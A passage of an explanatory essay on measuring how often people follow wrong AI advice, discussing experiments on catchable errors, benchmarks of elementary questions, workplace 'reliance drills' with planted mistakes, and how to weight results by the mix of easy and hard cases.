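| Looking up facts on the web | 180 | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Answering questions about long texts | 180 | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 89 | 16 (18%) |
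| Graduate-level science | 88 | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 71 | 5 (7%) |
| Judging whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious | 184 | 49 | 28 (57%) |

"People right" means that the majority of three answers was right. This standard is much looser than the ones described earlier for selecting cases, since a question that only 60% of people can answer has a 65% chance of passing. It is even weaker in the last row, where the questions had two options, so the majority of three guesses would have been right on about half of the AI's errors.

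The participants were not specialists, and experts would probably have caught more of the science errors. Participants could also search the web and consult other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone, so their answers are not a strict baseline for unaided performance. Xu and colleagues also deliberately looked for sources on which AI does much better than lay people. For these reasons, neither the 8.9% nor the 29% is an estimate for everyday use. People and the AI did tend to get the same questions wrong. People were right on 59% of the questions that the AI got right, twice the share for those it got wrong.

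A follow-up experiment shows that following wrong advice can be common without lowering accuracy. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed new participants its two most likely answers, with explanations. On 76 questions that the model had got wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They still answered 24.6% correctly, compared with 19.3% for people who saw no suggestions. The researchers call this overreliance because the suggestions helped significantly only where the AI was right. But people rarely answered these questions correctly without help, so wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy, and the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

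The results differ for questions that people could answer without help. Among all 191 low-confidence questions, the researchers found 15 on which both suggestions were wrong and the majority was right without them but wrong with them. On 18 others with two wrong suggestions, the majority was right despite seeing them. So when both suggestions were wrong and the unaided majority was right, the majority that saw the suggestions was wrong at least 45% of the time (15 out of at most 33). Some of that is luck, because three people can be right on a question that another three get wrong. Still, a researcher who had selected only the questions that unaided people got right would have reported serious harm, while one who used all 76 errors would have reported none.

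### Whether natural errors of this kind are becoming scarce

Humanity's First Exam, a collection of elementary questions by Kelly and colleagues, is a good place to look for catchable errors. Its 544 questions grew out of ones that at least one model had got wrong in May or June 2026. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try in November, so running one of them through the whole set once would give a researcher between 11 and 22 errors. However, most of the questions are private. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google has published only 112, which would yield perhaps two to four errors.

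These scores don't prove that models improved over the summer. A starting question qualified if one model failed it once, so the best models may already have been getting most of these questions right.

The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To meet the consistency requirement and pass a family, a model must answer every variant correctly on all four tries. A model that made mistakes at random on 3% of its answers would pass only 61% of families. The five best models passed 86% on average, so their mistakes must cluster in a few families where they fail repeatedly. Because of this clustering, a researcher can find those families by asking each question many times and then store the wrong answers.

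Most of these families probably involve pictures. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of the models' wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Catchable errors on elementary written questions are becoming hard to find, at least among the best models.

They are easier to find in some specialised written tasks. *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for civic information, gave 150 of its questions to people, who got 92.7% right. The best of ten models got 77.3%. If the human figure counts one answer per question, people missed 11 questions and the model missed 34, so people must have been right on at least 23 of the questions it missed. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), students on a graduate course each proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading models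 of about October 2025 got wrong. From the roughly 287 candidates, the researchers removed any that models solved easily or people found too hard. Google is now running a public contest, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that models still get wrong. Researchers can evidently still collect natural errors, but they have to search for them.

Rarer errors aren't necessarily harder to catch. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 13% of the web look-ups, and people were right on 46% of those it got wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI was wrong on 81% of the questions, and people were right on 7% of those. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, and people could catch a larger share of them. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares tasks and doesn't show a trend over time.

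The rarity of natural errors strengthens the case for scripted ones in written tasks, because waiting for natural ones would take too long. It also makes scripted results easier to misread. Participants may be responding to a mistake that a current model makes once in 10,000 answers, and the switching rate doesn't show how rare that mistake is. Using real errors avoids this problem only for a while, because a mistake saved from last year's model may be one that no current model makes.

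Scripted errors should also look like real ones. GPT-5-mini's statistically adjusted confidence averaged 65% on the 85 questions that only people got right, compared with 77% to 81% on questions it got right. Confidence flagged few of the errors because it overlapped so much between right and wrong answers. A scripted mistake presented with obvious hesitation would be easier to catch than most of these errors. A sensible compromise is to script most errors with the tone and confidence of real ones and include a few stored real errors of similar difficulty. If people follow both kinds about equally often, the scripts are probably realistic enough.

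### Planting errors at work

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose testing people with catchable errors at work instead of in a laboratory. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts mistakes into the AI advice its staff receive and sees who rejects them. The drills are modelled on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails. They define overreliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone, so the planted mistake has to be one that the worker would not have made without the advice.

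In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. As a drill, about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical mistake. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks it and flags the doctor as potentially over-reliant. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent, and they get a debriefing afterwards so that they don't become too sceptical of the AI. Where a false report could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment.

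An organisation seldom knows how its staff would do on each case without AI. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a competent person, given enough time, completes without errors. Even a small planted mistake then makes the AI worse than the worker. If there are no such tasks, the organisation can plant mistakes of varying severity and treat missing a serious one as stronger evidence of overreliance than missing a minor one. It could also choose mistakes that contradict something on the worker's screen, such as a drug listed among the patient's allergies, and avoid mistakes that staff often made before they had the AI. Better still, it could ask a dozen colleagues to handle the same cases without the AI. A case is a poor drill if several of them make the planted mistake themselves.

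Without a check that people can answer correctly on their own, following wrong advice in a drill may reflect ignorance rather than overreliance. Hunter and colleagues showed how easily a language model can produce misleading advice by having one attribute a particular heart sound to a narrowed valve when the right answer was a hole between two chambers. A medical student who accepts this may not know the sign, and would have failed without the AI. Checking that people can answer correctly given enough time leaves another problem, because a busy doctor writing 50 emails a day makes mistakes without AI too.

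That doctor also meets few drills, about 11 a year at one per thousand emails. If she misses only one planted error in 20, she still has a 43% chance of being flagged for at least one miss during the year. A colleague who misses 40% will almost certainly be flagged too. Their yearly totals would differ much more, averaging about half a miss for her and more than four for the colleague. A manager should therefore count misses over a long period before judging anyone.

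Even a reliable count of missed errors would not show whether a worker misses them because she trusts the AI too much or because she has no time to check. Passing every drill would not show that she judges the AI's advice well, because someone who rejects nearly everything it writes will also pass, while throwing away good advice. The organisation therefore also needs to look at how the worker handles correct drafts.

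Hunter and colleagues outline a trial to test whether drills work. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. The researchers would count the questions that more students got right without the AI than with it, and see whether drills reduced that number. The no-AI group is a strength, but the count needs careful interpretation because, even if the AI had no effect, chance would put the unaided students ahead on nearly half of the questions. Average accuracy on the questions where the AI was wrong would be a better measure.

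### Weighting by how common each kind of case is

The charge of artificiality is fair as far as it goes. Nobody's working day consists of errors that 95% of colleagues would have avoided. But a crash test is also artificial, and it is useful because it holds the collision fixed and measures how well the car protects people. Selected cases do the same for people's response to wrong advice. An estimate for practice then needs a second ingredient, which is how common each kind of case is:

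harmful switches per 100 AI errors = sum over strata of (share of AI errors in the stratum × harmful switches per 100 errors in it)

Suppose two offices use AI, and their staff respond to its errors in exactly the same way.

| | Easy cases | Medium cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Share of those who give up the right answer | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Harmful switches per 100 errors | 38 | 30 | 7 |
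| Share of the AI's errors in office A | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Share of the AI's errors in office B | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Office A has about 15 harmful switches per 100 AI errors, and office B has about 29. An experiment on easy cases alone would have given a rate of 38 for both. It would also have missed the medium cases, which cause the most harm in office A. A study meant to inform practice should therefore include some medium and hard cases, even if its main claim concerns the easy ones. If the AI in office A is wrong on 4% of its answers, about six of every 1,000 answers lead to a harmful switch. Anyone deciding whether to keep the AI would have to weigh those switches against the mistakes its correct answers prevent.

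Estimating the shares takes a lot of work. At an error rate of 4%, someone has to check about 2,500 answers to find 100 errors, and then measure how well people do on those cases without the AI. If ten of the 100 are easy, the true share of easy cases could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. The answers to check should be a random sample. Using a log of complaints would take less work, but the log contains the errors that people noticed, so it would overrepresent the ones people can catch.

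Weighting corrects only for the mix of cases. The weighted results apply to ordinary use only if people respond to a selected error as they would to a natural one of the same difficulty, and behave at work as they did in the experiment. If the AI was wrong on 25% of cases in the experiment but is wrong on 4% at work, people may check its advice less at work, and reweighting can't detect that. Varying the error rate between groups of participants would show how much this matters.

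*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that safety evaluations should measure how likely a person and an AI are to detect a problem together, how far their errors coincide, and how far people follow the AI. For others to work out such figures from an experiment on selected cases, the study has to report:

- how many candidate cases the researchers started with, the rule they used to select from them, and how many passed
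- for each case, the share of new, unaided people who got it right and the share who chose the AI's wrong answer
- results for each stratum, with the number of people and cases behind them
- whether each error was real or scripted and, if real, which model made it and how often it did so on repeated tries
- how often the AI was wrong during the experiment, when the errors came, and what participants knew about its accuracy
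- how people responded to correct advice, so that a general refusal to follow the AI doesn't pass for good judgment
- how common each stratum is among the AI's errors in the setting of interest, and how anyone knows

Few experimenters will have the last item, but they can leave it to whoever applies their results. A hospital that knows its own AI's errors can supply its own weights. It will have to update the weights whenever it changes models, but it can keep using the switching rates as long as its staff treat the AI's advice the same way.
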